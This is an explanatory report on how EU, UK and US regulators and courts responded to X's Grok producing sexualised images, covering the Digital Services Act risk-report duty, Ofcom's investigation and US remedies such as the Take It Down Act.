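The Digital Services Act can require a platform to send the European Commission a risk report before introducing features with a critical effect on the platform's risks, as Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* explains. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating whether X had met this duty and had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

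Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the EU should enforce this existing law vigorously before relying on new ones. Her argument is strong in Grok's case, because a serious risk assessment would have had to consider the photo-editing feature. But the duty to assess risks applies to very large platforms and search engines, so a small company with a stand-alone video generator would be covered only by the AI Act's bans.

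UK law has a similar gap. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, partly to examine whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). In February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Katten explains that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't generate pornography. If the user posts the chatbot's output on a social network, the Act applies to it as it would to any other post.

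Ofcom also planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts it controlled. In October, it narrowed the investigation to illegal content, after X fixed a separate problem that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that Ofcom would make a provisional finding against X before any final decision, and that X could respond to it. Ofcom could then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Eleven months after the scandal began, Ofcom had not made a provisional finding.

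In the United States, Grok continued to operate in January with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). The Take It Down Act now gives victims a right to fast removal of published images, but it doesn't require companies to test generators before release. Victims can also sue, as in a March class action in California against xAI over sexualised images of apparent minors. Such cases could eventually make companies pay for harm their early releases cause.
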